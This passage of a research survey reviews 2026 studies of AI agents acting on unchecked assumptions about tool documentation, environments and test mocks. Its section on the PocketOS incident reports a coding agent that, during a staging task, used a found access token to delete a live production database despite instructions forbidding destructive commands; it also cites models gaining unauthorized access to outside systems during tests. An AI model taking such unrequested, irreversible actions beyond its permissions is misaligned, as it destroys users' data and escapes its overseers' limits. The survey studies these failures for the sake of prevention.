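Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description. For the other 17,030, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the description with the code twice, first to judge whether the two were consistent and then to judge whether they were inconsistent. They used a further prompt to settle disagreements between the two results. The model flagged 1,907 tools (11.2%) as inconsistent, and 35% of the servers had at least one. The most common problem was a description of a capability that the code lacked.

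The researchers then checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand and found eight false alarms and five misses. The unflagged group is much larger, so those error rates imply about 2,200 inconsistent tools in all, or 13%.

Servers also depart from the protocol itself. *MCPGuard* (2026) sent malformed values while opening connections to 32 public servers, including some from Google and Microsoft, and all 32 accepted them. The researchers were testing for gaps they had already found in a shared programming kit, so the result is better evidence that one defect can spread widely than that 32 teams made separate mistakes.

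Missing documentation appears to be even more common than incorrect documentation. Huang cites a 2020 study by Zhong and colleagues, which examined 5,334 parameters from nine software libraries. Each parameter had some rule about its value, and for 86.2% of them the rule appeared only in the code.

An agent may get no sign that it has broken such a rule. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service for finding people by job and company size. A search for the job level "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", the service found no one and reported no error. When the researchers wrote the size range as "51-200" instead of "51,200", it again reported no error but returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit, so it had ignored the limit.

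Li and colleagues sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 requests that broke a rule given in machine-readable form in the interface definition returned an error. Of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed silently. Almost all of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checks requests before passing them on and with which the researchers are affiliated. The difference therefore reflects whether a program could check the rule, and is little evidence of how carefully the vendors handle bad requests.

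They also gave ordinary search tasks to twelve language models. The only documentation for the "department" field was "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", although the service accepts 18 terms. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service did not accept. After the researchers added the accepted terms to the interface definition, this happened in none of 89 attempts.

Tests against live services also expose disagreements. In *APITestGenie*, Pereira, Lima and Faria (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo write test programs from an API's documentation and a requirement describing what users need. The model made three attempts at each of 25 requirements, across ten APIs, and 52 of the 75 resulting programs were valid tests. Of these, 31 passed, 12 failed because the API or its documentation did not match the requirement, two failed because the documentation lacked necessary information,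 and seven failed because of settings such as access tokens. The 12 failures may include the same defect more than once, since each requirement had three attempts.

In one test of Pet Store, a public API, the program created a pet and then requested it by its number, but the API did not return that pet. An agent that read only the reply to the first request would have seen nothing wrong. EvoMaster, an established testing program, could not find this defect because it tests each type of request separately. It did report 19 responses from the same API whose structure differed from the documentation.

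### Learning an undocumented tool by using it

If documents are unreliable, an agent might learn what a tool does by using it. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, tested this by removing documentation on purpose. They distinguish tools that somebody could describe but has not from tools, such as search engines, whose behavior is too complex for even their makers to describe fully. The benchmark has three parts:

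- **Function calls (150 tasks).** These are simple requests, such as fetching the weather, with two to four functions available. The researchers replaced each function's name with a label such as "function_1". They then deleted all other documentation, or kept only the description, or kept only the parameter names. The agent has to discover what each function does and what inputs it takes.
- **Chess (1,800 test positions).** At each turn the agent picks a tool, and the tool chooses the move. In one version, four tools each play strongly in one phase of the game and make random legal moves in the others. In another, three tools play at different strengths. The tools look identical, so the agent has to learn from the course of play when to use each.
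- **Search (747 test questions).** The answers are hard to find and may require many web pages. The agent has nine search tools, each covering one subject area, and in one version also a tool that searches everything. It has to learn what each tool covers, how to word queries and in what order to search.

The agents used GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable model for this kind of work, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Hallinan and colleagues compared three ways of rewriting the documentation. EasyTool, from 2024, condenses the existing text without calling the tool. Play2Prompt, from 2025, tries each tool separately on requests that it makes up. The researchers' own method, ToolObserver, learns from attempts at whole tasks:

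1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current documentation, which may be empty at first. The system records its reasoning, its calls and their results.
2. A second model, the editor, reads these records in batches of ten, together with the correct answers or a score. It drafts new tool descriptions from each batch.
3. The editor merges the drafts. It keeps rules that several batches support and drops the rest.
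4. The agent attempts the tasks again with the new descriptions, and the cycle repeats, for up to three rounds.

The function-call tasks have no training set because each task has its own tools. The agent attempts each task several times, and the editor works only from returned values and error messages, stopping when it has nothing left to change.

With all the function documentation removed, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks using ToolObserver and 44% using Play2Prompt. When only the descriptions remained, both models at first completed none, because they kept calling functions without inputs. ToolObserver raised the success rate to 86%, compared with 95% for the original documentation. The chess and search tasks were harder. In the table, chess scores are Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength, and search scores are percentages of correct answers.

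| Task | Model | True documentation | Opaque tools | ToolObserver | Play2Prompt | EasyTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, by phase | GPT-5 | 1411 | 728 | 1020 | 966 | 761 |
| Chess, by phase | GPT-5-mini | 1243 | 772 | 949 | 754 | 739 |
| Chess, by strength | GPT-5 | 2341 | 1572 | 1756 | 1622 | 1584 |
| Chess, by strength | GPT-5-mini | 2346 | 1674 | 1778 | 1481 | 1645 |
| Search, nine tools | GPT-5 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 21.9 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
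| Search, nine tools | GPT-5-mini | 9.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Search, with full search | GPT-5 | 27.8 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Search, with full search | GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 5.6 | 8.2 |

ToolObserver scored highest of the three methods in seven of the eight rows, but some of its gains were tiny. One rise, from 21.8% to 22.1%, amounts to about two questions. The older methods sometimes made the agent perform worse than it had with the opaque tools.

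Higher scores also don't mean the new descriptions are true. The chess tool for openings makes random moves in the endgame, yet ToolObserver's description recommends it for "simplified positions, especially endgames". The three general engines are the same chess program at different strength settings, but ToolObserver describes the weakest as excellent at spotting tactical wins and the strongest as a solid defender that tends to pass up attacks. Hallinan and colleagues treat such descriptions as nuances that the method has learned.

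One likely cause of the errors in ToolObserver's descriptions is that each training record covered ten moves, during which the agent could use several tools, so a good result did not show which tool produced it. Giving each tool the same position and comparing the moves would have been a better test. An agent that trusts these descriptions is still relying on false documentation, even though the descriptions came from observation.

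### Conditions that an error message does not reveal

The Chinese chipmaker Changxin Memory Technologies has a system based on experiments that change one thing at a time. *ZhuLong* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's agent, which writes scripts for chip-design software whose documentation leaves out many conditions. Some conditions concern types. For example, one function needs a special list called CStringList and does not work with an ordinary Python list. Others concern the program's state. The function aeCreateRect draws a rectangle only if the program's graphical window is active, whereas dbCrtRect works on the design directly.

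Before any task begins, an exploring agent reads each function's documentation and looks for gaps. It writes short scripts to test, for example, whether a parameter accepts an empty list or a negative number, and adds the results to the documentation.

On 158 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 23.6% of the time alone and 32.3% with a tool for searching the documentation. When it could also run its code and read the results, it succeeded 75.3% of the time, and the explored documentation raised this to 78.5%. Observing results during the task therefore helped far more than better documentation, although the explored documentation also reduced tool calls per attempt by 22%.

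Even the full system failed 34 tasks, and Liu and colleagues attribute 12 of those failures to misuse of the API, including cases involving undocumented conditions. In Task 098, the agent had to delete some figures from a design. It passed an ordinary Python list of figures to a function that selects them, and the call succeeded. It then called the function that deletes the selection, but that call failed because the list was the wrong type and the first function had never properly recorded the selection.

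The agent saw only the message "Error: Failed to delete the selected figures." This contained no information about the list or the selection, and it came from the second function, although the mistake was in the call to the first. The agent ran its code five more times, each time changing only the test code it had written, never the list.

So the agent had evidence that something was wrong, but not of what it was. Reading the selection after the first call, if the software allows that, would have located the fault. The earlier exploration did not prevent the failure, perhaps because testing functions one at a time can miss a condition that links two of them.

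### What repaired documentation is worth

Huang's *SPRING-5*, from November 2026, measures how much rewritten documentation helps. The benchmark has 20 tools and 344 tasks. Each tool comes with two descriptions, one that omits an important rule and one that includes it. Two engineers besides Huang checked that a competent programmer would not guess the missing rule from the interface.

Most earlier studies counted only correct answers, but poor documentation can also make an agent use three calls where one would do. Huang therefore divides the number of calls by the fewest that a correct solution needs, and calls the result the cost index, C. A wrong answer counts as 25 calls, the most an agent may make. The benefit of a repair is the share of the avoidable cost that it removes:

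gap closed = (C before − C after) / (C before − 1)

In one run, rewriting the defective descriptions lowered the cost index from 13.35 to 9.16. This closed about 34% of the gap between the original index and 1, calculated as (13.35 − 9.16) / (13.35 − 1). Over 93% of the charged calls came from the penalty for wrong answers, so the index mostly measures how many tasks the agent got right.

Huang compared five methods on GPT-5.6 Luna, including his own versions of EasyTool and DRAFT. DRAFT is an earlier method that probes a tool and rewrites its description in rounds.

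| Method | Evidence it uses | Gap closed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | The tool's interface definition | 1.0% | −10.3% to 12.3% |
| DRAFT | Its own trial calls | 10.4% | −1.4% to 25.6% |
| Continuous revision | One recorded session at a time | 12.9% | −2.8% to 32.6% |
| Single rewrite | All recorded training sessions | 32.9% | 14.4% to 55.0% |
| Repeated rewrites | All sessions, marked right or wrong | 58.2% | 35.2% to 79.5% |

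EasyTool's result is unsurprising because rewording a text cannot supply a rule that the text never contained. The single rewrite did better mainly because it used more evidence. With one session per tool it closed 14.2% of the gap, about the same as continuous revision with a similar number of sessions. With three per tool it closed 24.9%. The marked sessions are like the correct answers that ToolObserver's editor receives in training, and an agent at work would rarely have such information. The honest descriptions closed about 98% of the gap, so the missing information was enough to solve nearly all the tasks. The methods recovered only part of that information.

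Small differences between methods mean little here. Huang evaluated identical descriptions repeatedly and found that the ratio between two results could range from 0.64 to 1.56. About one comparison in eight would have counted as an improvement even though the descriptions were the same.

Repairs triggered only by an error also miss many wrong answers. With the defective descriptions, Luna gave 1,597 wrong answers, and 857 of those sessions had no rejected call, refusal or retry.

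Adding a true statement to a tool's description can cause a new mistake. One method correctly added an access requirement to the description of a document search tool, saying that the user must have access rights to the region searched. Some agents then called a neighboring tool for checking access instead. This happened in at most 3% of calls in any run, but never with the original or honest descriptions. A rewrite that works well for one agent may also work badly for another, since *DocsChisel* (2026) found that no fixed style of documentation worked best across models and tasks. The tools in SPRING-5 never change, but if a real service changed while someone was recording sessions, a single rewrite would mix the old behavior with the new.

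### When agents recover from a wrong document

A wrong document often does no harm. The October 2026 study of agent skills found at least one inconsistency in about two-thirds of the 575 skills it examined. To test the effects of such flaws, the researchers built 49 tasks around real inconsistencies, each designed so that the most direct solution would run into the flaw. They also made a minimally corrected copy of each skill. Three models attempted every task three times with each version, which gave 441 pairs of runs.

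In 97 pairs (22%), the flaw spoiled the result, meaning the relevant check failed with the original skill and passed with the corrected one. In 155 pairs (35%), the agent ran into the flaw but still passed the check. In another 103, the check failed with both versions, and in the remaining 86, the flaw had no effect or the agent never used it. The tasks steered agents toward the flaws, so harm is probably rarer in ordinary use.

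A flawed skill was also better than none. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 69% of the checks without a skill, 87% with the flawed original and 89% with the corrected version. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 53%, 74% and 88%, so the correction helped it much more. Both models nearly always read the skill, but DeepSeek recovered from the flaw in 56% of its runs and Haiku in only 27%.

The kind of flaw also mattered. Agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases where the documentation and code plainly contradicted each other, but 41 of the 97 spoiled results came from documentation that described something the code did not do. For example, one skill's instructions require a chart's data to be in a fixed order, but its example script never sorts the data. The script can still draw a chart, so the agent may see no reason to look for a missing step.

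Recovery is easier with skills than with many other tools because the agent can read and change their scripts on its own disk. Agents couldn't read the people-search service's code, and its empty replies looked like ordinary results. Li and colleagues found that agents had tried another search term in only 11 of 94 runs that ended with an empty reply, and none of those attempts worked. One agent looking for people in information security tried "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it".

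A more specific error message would have helped. When Monid rejected a request, its message named the faulty parameter and listed the permitted values. The vendors' own rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent has to guess, much as it did in Task 098.

In the skills study, agents that recovered still spent an average of 12 turns, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path. Correcting the document in advance did not reliably save that effort, because the corrected skills often gave the agents more work to do. Among the 103 pairs in which both versions failed, the corrected skill lowered the score in 28, by an average of 38 percentage points.

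## Surroundings assumed instead of read

Many of the facts an agent needs aren't in any manual because they concern one particular computer, project or account. The agent may need to know whether a file exists, what a customer's shopping cart contains, or which database a setting points to. It can usually find out with one read-only command. If it doesn't check, it may assume that things are as somebody wants them to be (the first form of the error) or as they usually are in similar systems (the third).

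### Files and packages that do not exist

Coding agents often name files and modules that are not there. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent on problems from public Python projects. They describe the mistake in terms of preconditions. Let φ(a) be the set of statements that must be true for an action a to work as intended, and let s be the state of the workspace just before the action. The false preconditions are then

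H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s },

and the researchers count the action as a mistake if this set has any members. In one example, an agent tried to import a module called textual.src, but the project keeps that code in src/textual.

Of the 120,801 calls in these runs, 9,595 (8%) had a false precondition. At least one such call occurred in 47% of the failed runs and 32% of the successful ones. About 43% of the mistakes involved files and folders, and 42% involved Python modules and the names defined in them. Most of the rest involved the agent's own tools. For example, one agent meant to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file, but the search tool took "100" as the file's name.

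This is only an approximate count of grounding failures, because it omits lucky guesses and may include deliberate probes, such as trying to open a file to find out whether it exists. Whether the agent was guessing or probing, it learns from the error message what it had not observed. Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 cases in which a command failed. In 70% of them, the agent got the command to work after a median of three steps. In the other 30%, it never retried the command, and the run ended in failure.

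The StateMirror program looks up these facts in advance. It reads each proposed command, lists the files, modules and arguments that the command depends on, and checks them without running the command. In a test on 2,508 actions, it flagged 1,075, of which 1,011 were real mistakes, and missed another 390 mistakes. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds. Three language models judged the same actions from a summary of the project, and the most accurate was right 62% of the time, compared with 82% for StateMirror. In a live trial on 79 tasks, the program's warnings reduced running time by 16% and text processed by 12%, but did not increase the number of tasks the agents solved. This may be because the agents would have learned of most of these mistakes from error messages anyway.

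An invented package name can do more harm. A package is software that programmers download by name from a public registry, and anyone can register an unused name. If a model keeps inventing the same name, an attacker can publish malware under it and wait for someone to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave 39,969 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name. In 2024, the average share of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The five newer models had 104 invented names in common. They answered without consulting the registries, so an agent that looks names up may do better.

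*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names that small local models invent already exist on PyPI, the main Python registry, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Checking that such a name exists therefore doesn't show that it is the package the agent needs. The agent has to look at what the package contains or who publishes it.

### Information never obtained and information overlooked

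A missing file produces an error, but an action based on a false assumption may succeed without one. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on *writes*, actions that change the environment, such as placing an order or deleting an email. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the user's shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. If the agent orders whatever is in the cart, the user gets those too.

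The user required that the order contain only items on the checklist, and the agent treated this as a fact about the cart. The test for the first form exposes the mistake. If nobody changes the cart, an order will contain the three extra items, so the agent has to remove them. It could have found them with one call to display the cart.

Jiang and colleagues define when a write is properly grounded. At step t, the agent's context is

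c_t = (τ, a₀, o₀, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

where τ is the task, each a is an earlier action and each o is what the environment returned. A proposed write w is *action-ready* if it meets two conditions:

- The context contains the information w needs: that the action is available, the correct values for its arguments, and any constraints on it.
- Nothing in w contradicts that information.

The researchers call a failure *incomplete* if the information never entered the context, and *overlooked* if it did but the write contradicts it. Both are grounding failures, because an observation that contradicts a statement doesn't support it, but they need different remedies. An agent that never displayed the cart should probe for its contents, while an agent that displayed the cart and then ordered everything should reread what it already has.

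To find out how common these failures are, the researchers took 30 failed runs from each of two benchmarks. AppWorld has tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payments. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household chores, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In both, the agent ran on GPT-5-mini and used ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

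| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Information never obtained | 11 (37%) | 8 (27%) |
| Information overlooked | 10 (33%) | 20 (67%) |
| Other | 9 (30%) | 2 (7%) |

The AppWorld cases include examples of the third form. Agents sometimes found the right note or document but wrote code to extract data from it without reading it first, so the code depended on a guess about the format. One agent assumed a field was called card_id when it was actually called payment_card_id. Another had to delete a payment card from all the user's apps, but it deleted the card from one app and never checked what the others stored.

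The AppWorld shares are rough estimates because Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels and there were only 30 cases. The 95% interval for the 37% figure runs from about 22% to 54%.

The ALFWorld shares are harder to interpret because a script assigned the labels according to how far the agent got. If the agent never saw the object it needed, the script recorded the information as never obtained. If the agent saw the object but did not pick it up, heat it or put it in the right place, it recorded the information as overlooked. An agent that saw a mug and then wandered until the run ended would therefore count as having overlooked something. The two-thirds figure shows that most failures came after the agent had seen the object, but not that the agent acted against what it had seen.

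### Looking before each write

ACCORD is also the name of the researchers' method for preventing these failures. Its first part is a short addition to the agent's instructions, telling it to explore the environment before starting and to inspect actual content instead of guessing. The second part is another language model, the *grounding agent*, which intervenes before each write:

1. The main agent proposes an action. If the action only reads, it runs immediately. AppWorld's interface marks which calls can change something, so the system can recognize writes automatically.
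2. If the action is a write, the system pauses it and gives the grounding agent the proposal, the task and the record of the run so far.
3. The grounding agent searches the record for relevant facts. If any are missing, it makes read-only calls to obtain them.
4. If it approves the write, the write runs. If it rejects it, the system removes the attempt from the record and adds the grounding agent's evidence, and the main agent proposes another action.

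The grounding agent may report only what it observed and what the main agent should look up, not its opinion. It approves a write if it cannot tell whether the write is correct. After a set number of rejections, the system lets writes through regardless.

Finishing a task also counts as a write. In an example from the grounding agent's instructions, the main agent is about to answer that a user has 23 playlists. The grounding agent requests the list again, reads every page, and confirms the number. The same check would have caught the mistake made by the shop's agent, which read only the first 100 charges.

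ALFWorld needed a simpler version without approvals or rejections. Before every action, the grounding agent reports the current state, including where the main agent is, what it is carrying and which places it has not visited. The main agent then reads this report and chooses its action again.

The results, as percentages of tasks completed, are as follows.

| Benchmark | Model | ReAct | ACCORD |
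|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | GPT-5-mini | 63.7 | 78.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 | 92.3 |
| AppWorld, normal | Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| AppWorld, challenge | GPT-5-mini | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| AppWorld, challenge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| AppWorld, challenge | Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1 | 69.8 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5-mini | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 80.7 | 88.1 |
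| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0 | 40.4 |

ACCORD helped in every case. The ALFWorld results are less certain than their consistency suggests, because the test has only 109 tasks and each of the three models improved by eight tasks.

The added instructions seem to have helped GPT-5-mini more than the grounding agent did, at least on the harder tasks, although Jiang and colleagues regard the grounding agent as the main part of their method and the instructions as support. In their breakdown, the instructions alone raised the challenge score from 42.0% to 60.4%, and the grounding agent added another 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the instructions added 8.3 points and the grounding agent 6.0. A large part of the problem was apparently that the agent could inspect its surroundings but didn't unless told to.

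When the agent looks also matters. Used alone, the instruction to inspect content raised the normal score to 69.6%, while the instruction to explore at the start lowered it slightly, to 61.9%. The researchers attribute this to an early survey happening before the agent knows what it will need. By the time it makes a particular write, the relevant fact may be many steps back in the record, or the survey may have missed it.

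In a comparison method called Self-Refine, the model criticized and revised each proposed write before making it, without consulting the environment. Scores fell to 60.1% on the normal tasks, 40.1% on the challenge tasks and 62.4% on ALFWorld. While reviewing an action, the model often made a wrong assumption about the environment and then confidently rejected the action because of it.

The extra observations add overhead. By the tenth write in a normal AppWorld task, an agent using ACCORD had made an average of 40 read calls, compared with 24 for the standard agent. The grounding agent also uses its own additional text on every write.

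### A storage location that did not exist

AppWorld's apps are simpler than most business software. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested a coding agent on Odoo, a program that companies use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. They filled it with a fictional company's data and wrote 20 tasks of increasing difficulty. The agent, running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote and ran its own scripts. It had access to the database and brief examples of five kinds of record, but no full documentation, so it had to discover the rest by looking.

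The agent using Claude scored above 80% on the ten easy tasks, such as choosing the cheapest supplier. Its failures on harder tasks were of several kinds, one of which the researchers summarize as "correct code, incorrect world model".

In one example, an agent had to scrap some circuit boards damaged by condensation. It reasoned that boards with water damage must be in a fridge and wrote a query for a storage location called "Fridge". The company had no such location, and the boards were in the warehouse with everything else. The query ran without an error and returned nothing, so the agent concluded that someone had already discarded the boards.

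The agent assumed it knew where a company would keep such boards. It also assumed that an empty result meant the boards were gone, when it could equally mean that the agent had searched in the wrong place. A list of storage locations would have corrected the first assumption, and a search for the boards in every location would have corrected both. Reviewing the code would have revealed neither, since the query did what the agent intended. Odoo gave no warning either, because it rejects misspelled field names but accepts a search that finds nothing as valid. Agents using the people-search service had the same difficulty with its empty replies.

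In another case, a company's policy was to order only from American suppliers. Every supplier's record had a field for the country, but the agent didn't read it. Instead, it wrote code that accepted a supplier if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. Ivanov and colleagues classify this as a lazy shortcut, because the agent understood the policy and implemented it badly. But the code also depends on an assumption about the environment, that a supplier's name indicates its country.

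These individual examples from the trial show that the error occurs outside programming tasks, but the trial gives no rate for either failure.

### Answers in the agent's own files

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often the missing information is available to the agent. Qi, Liu and colleagues took 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, along with the developers' tests for them. They removed the tests and the code that implements the required behavior. An agent then had to write a new test from the requirement, the names of the relevant functions and the remaining files.

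A test can pass without checking much, so the researchers also measured whether each test would detect faults. They introduced many small faults into the software, such as a reversed condition, and recorded which ones made the developers' own test fail. They counted a new test as adequate if it passed on the correct software and detected every fault that the developers' test detected. Codex, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had the highest pass rate. Its tests passed for 82.8% of the requirements but were adequate for only 33.8%.

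Qi and colleagues examined 200 tests that passed but missed faults, 40 from each of five combinations of agent and model. In 120 of them, the missing information was in the agent's workspace, for example in helper code or in *fixtures*, a project's data files for testing. In most of the other 80, the information was only in the developers' tests, which the researchers had removed, so the agent could not have found it.

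One requirement from python-docx, a library for handling Word documents, described a document setting called a latent style without explaining how to create one for the test. The developers' test loads a prepared document from the project's fixtures. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, instead built the style in its own code. That is a normal way to write a test, and the test passed, but it detected only 10 of the 110 faults that the developers' test detects. Across the python-docx tasks for which the developers used a fixture file, 82% of the passing tests that also used one were adequate, compared with 25% of those that built the starting state themselves.

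The 120 cases may include both of Jiang and colleagues' categories, since an agent might never have opened the fixture file or might have read it and built its own version anyway. In another experiment, as with ACCORD, an instruction to look was enough for a substantial gain. The researchers added a paragraph to the prompt telling the agent to set up each starting condition with the project's own fixtures, helpers and entry points. On 231 tasks from two projects, this raised the share of adequate tests by 6 percentage points for Codex with DeepSeek, 8 with GPT-6 Sol and 15 with GPT-6 Luna. These gains suggest that the agents could have used the information if they had looked for it.

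Some tests failed, often because the agent had invented part of the project. Nonexistent or wrongly connected classes, functions and services accounted for 45% of the failures with DeepSeek and 41% with GPT-6 Luna. In 40 tests for PrestaShop, an online shop program, Luna called Tools::link_rewrite(), a function PrestaShop does not have. The researchers had removed only the bodies of functions and left their names and inputs in the files, so a text search would have shown that this one did not exist.

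Other tests failed because they called a real function in a way that its code rejects. Such restrictions don't appear in a function's name and inputs, but they often appear in the surrounding code. When agents could read that code, this problem caused 13% of the failures with DeepSeek and 32% with Luna. When they couldn't, the shares rose to 34% and 51%. So the agents used the surrounding code when they had it, though not consistently.

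### A live database deleted during work on a test copy

An agent's instructions can also be wrong about its surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

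In April 2026, an agent that was supposed to be working on a test copy of PocketOS's system deleted the company's live database. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts of the deletion.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor. It was doing a routine task in *staging*, the copy of the system where developers test changes before applying them to *production*, the live version. It found that some login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage on Railway. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses. It used the token to send Railway a single request, made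 up of the command volumeDelete and the ID of the volume, which held the production database.

When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had "guessed" the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It said it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation on the subject.

The agent wrote this account afterwards, when asked, so it is weaker evidence than a record of its reasoning before the command would be. A model asked to explain a disaster may produce a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. But this one fits the other facts. The task concerned staging, the request did not specify an environment, and neither Crane nor Railway mentions the agent trying to find out what the volume was for.

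The agent's guess combines the first and third forms of the error. Hosting companies usually keep staging and production apart, and Railway says its environments are for this. But "work in staging does not affect production" is also a requirement on whoever does the work. Careless work with a token that gives access to both can affect production, so the agent had to make the statement true by choosing its commands correctly. It could not safely test its guess by deleting something, but it could have looked up which environment and service used the volume.

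In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that an API request deleted a volume immediately and permanently, while the same action on Railway's website had a 48-hour delay during which the user could cancel it. Abdelwahab's earlier post on Railway's blog shows how one operation could behave in both ways. The function it describes schedules a deletion for later only if the caller turns on the delay and supplies certain details, and otherwise deletes the volume at once. Someone who had deleted volumes only through the website would have had no evidence of how the API handled deletion. Neither account indicates that the agent was counting on the delay.

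Crane and Railway disagree about some of the circumstances. Crane writes that all Railway tokens give full access, but Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds and explains that this token had the broadest access because the process for creating it did not make the choice clear. When writing about 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had restored the system from a three-month-old copy and believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the website, and that the company keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

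The deletion had other causes besides the false assumption. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. Even if the volume had belonged only to staging, the agent would have exceeded its task. The request would have failed if the token had carried narrower permissions, and a delay before deletion would have let Crane cancel it. Railway has since changed the API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours. This protects customers when an agent guesses wrongly about a volume, as long as someone notices in time.

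## Tests and mocks that repeat the assumption in the code

Agents usually test the code they write, but a passing test is evidence about the environment only if the test uses some part of that environment. If the agent has replaced the payment service or the file system with a mock, the agent wrote everything in the test, and a pass can seem to confirm a guess about the real system without checking it.

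### The same belief in the program and the mock

Suppose the shop's agent tests its payment program before charging any live orders. It has read in the documentation that a repeated key never causes a second charge, and it writes both the program and the mock on that basis:

```python
def pay(service, order, amount):
    while True:
        try:
            return service.charge(order, amount)
        except TimeoutError:
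            continue                  # repeat with the same key

class MockPayments:
    def __init__(self):
        self.charges = {}             # one charge per key
        self.lose_reply = True

    def charge(self, key, amount):
        self.charges[key] = amount
        if self.lose_reply:
            self.lose_reply = False
            raise TimeoutError        # charged, but no reply
        return "success"

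def test_one_charge_after_timeout():
    service = MockPayments()
    pay(service, "order-17", 40)
    assert len(service.charges) == 1
```

The mock records the charge but drops the first reply, so the program sends the request again. The mock stores charges in a dictionary with one entry per key. The second request has the same key, so its charge overwrites the first. Only one charge remains, and the test passes.

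The real company's duplicate protection does not work, so the same two requests produce two charges. To imitate that service, the agent would have to append every charge to a list instead of using the dictionary, and then the test would fail. Nothing in the program or the test result shows which version of the mock is correct.

Call the false property D′. The mock has this property because the agent wrote it that way. A pass therefore shows at most that D′ and the program together yield R, and only in the cases the test tries. It gives no support to D′ itself, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

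P(D′ | pass) / P(not D′ | pass) = P(D′) / P(not D′) × P(pass | D′) / P(pass | not D′)

The test never contacts the payment company, so it is equally likely to pass whether D′ is true or false. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the odds on D′ stay the same, however many tests with this mock pass. Measuring code coverage would not reveal the problem either, because this test alone runs every line of the payment function.

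The test does provide evidence about the program. If the program made up a new key for each attempt, the dictionary would hold two entries and the test would fail. Having someone else write the mock would help only if that person had other evidence about the service. A second agent with the same documentation would probably write the same dictionary.

### Tests that copy a mistake from the code

A model that reads a program before testing it may also treat the program's mistakes as intended behavior. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, studied this with 11 language models and 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects and their fixes. One method should return true when two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types of object. The buggy version returned false when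 the types differed. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring the method to return false.

Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy code and fails on the corrected code. Models that saw the buggy code wrote significantly more misguided tests, and fewer tests that exposed the bug, than models that saw the corrected code. Their measure is stricter than that of an earlier study, which counted every test that passed on the buggy code. Most of those tests also pass on the corrected code, because they never reach the bug.

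The researchers reduced the problem by having a model describe what the method should do, then giving the test writer this description instead of the code. Adding a description while keeping the code made little difference.

Hiding the code would not have helped the shop's agent, though. Its program does what S requires, but the agent is mistaken about the payment company. A test writer who knew only the program's purpose would still have to decide how the mock treats a repeated key.

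Code and tests can also miss the same case. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) gives the example of a function that divides money among a number of people. The rules required an error if there were zero people, but the model's function returned an empty list. Models tend not to try such inputs when they write tests freely, but an explicit list of the rules draws the test writer's attention to them.

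### How often agents add mocks

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) measured the use of mocks in 2,168 public GitHub repositories. The repositories were mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and each contained a settings file for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. The study covered all 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 and identified agents' work by author and co-author names.

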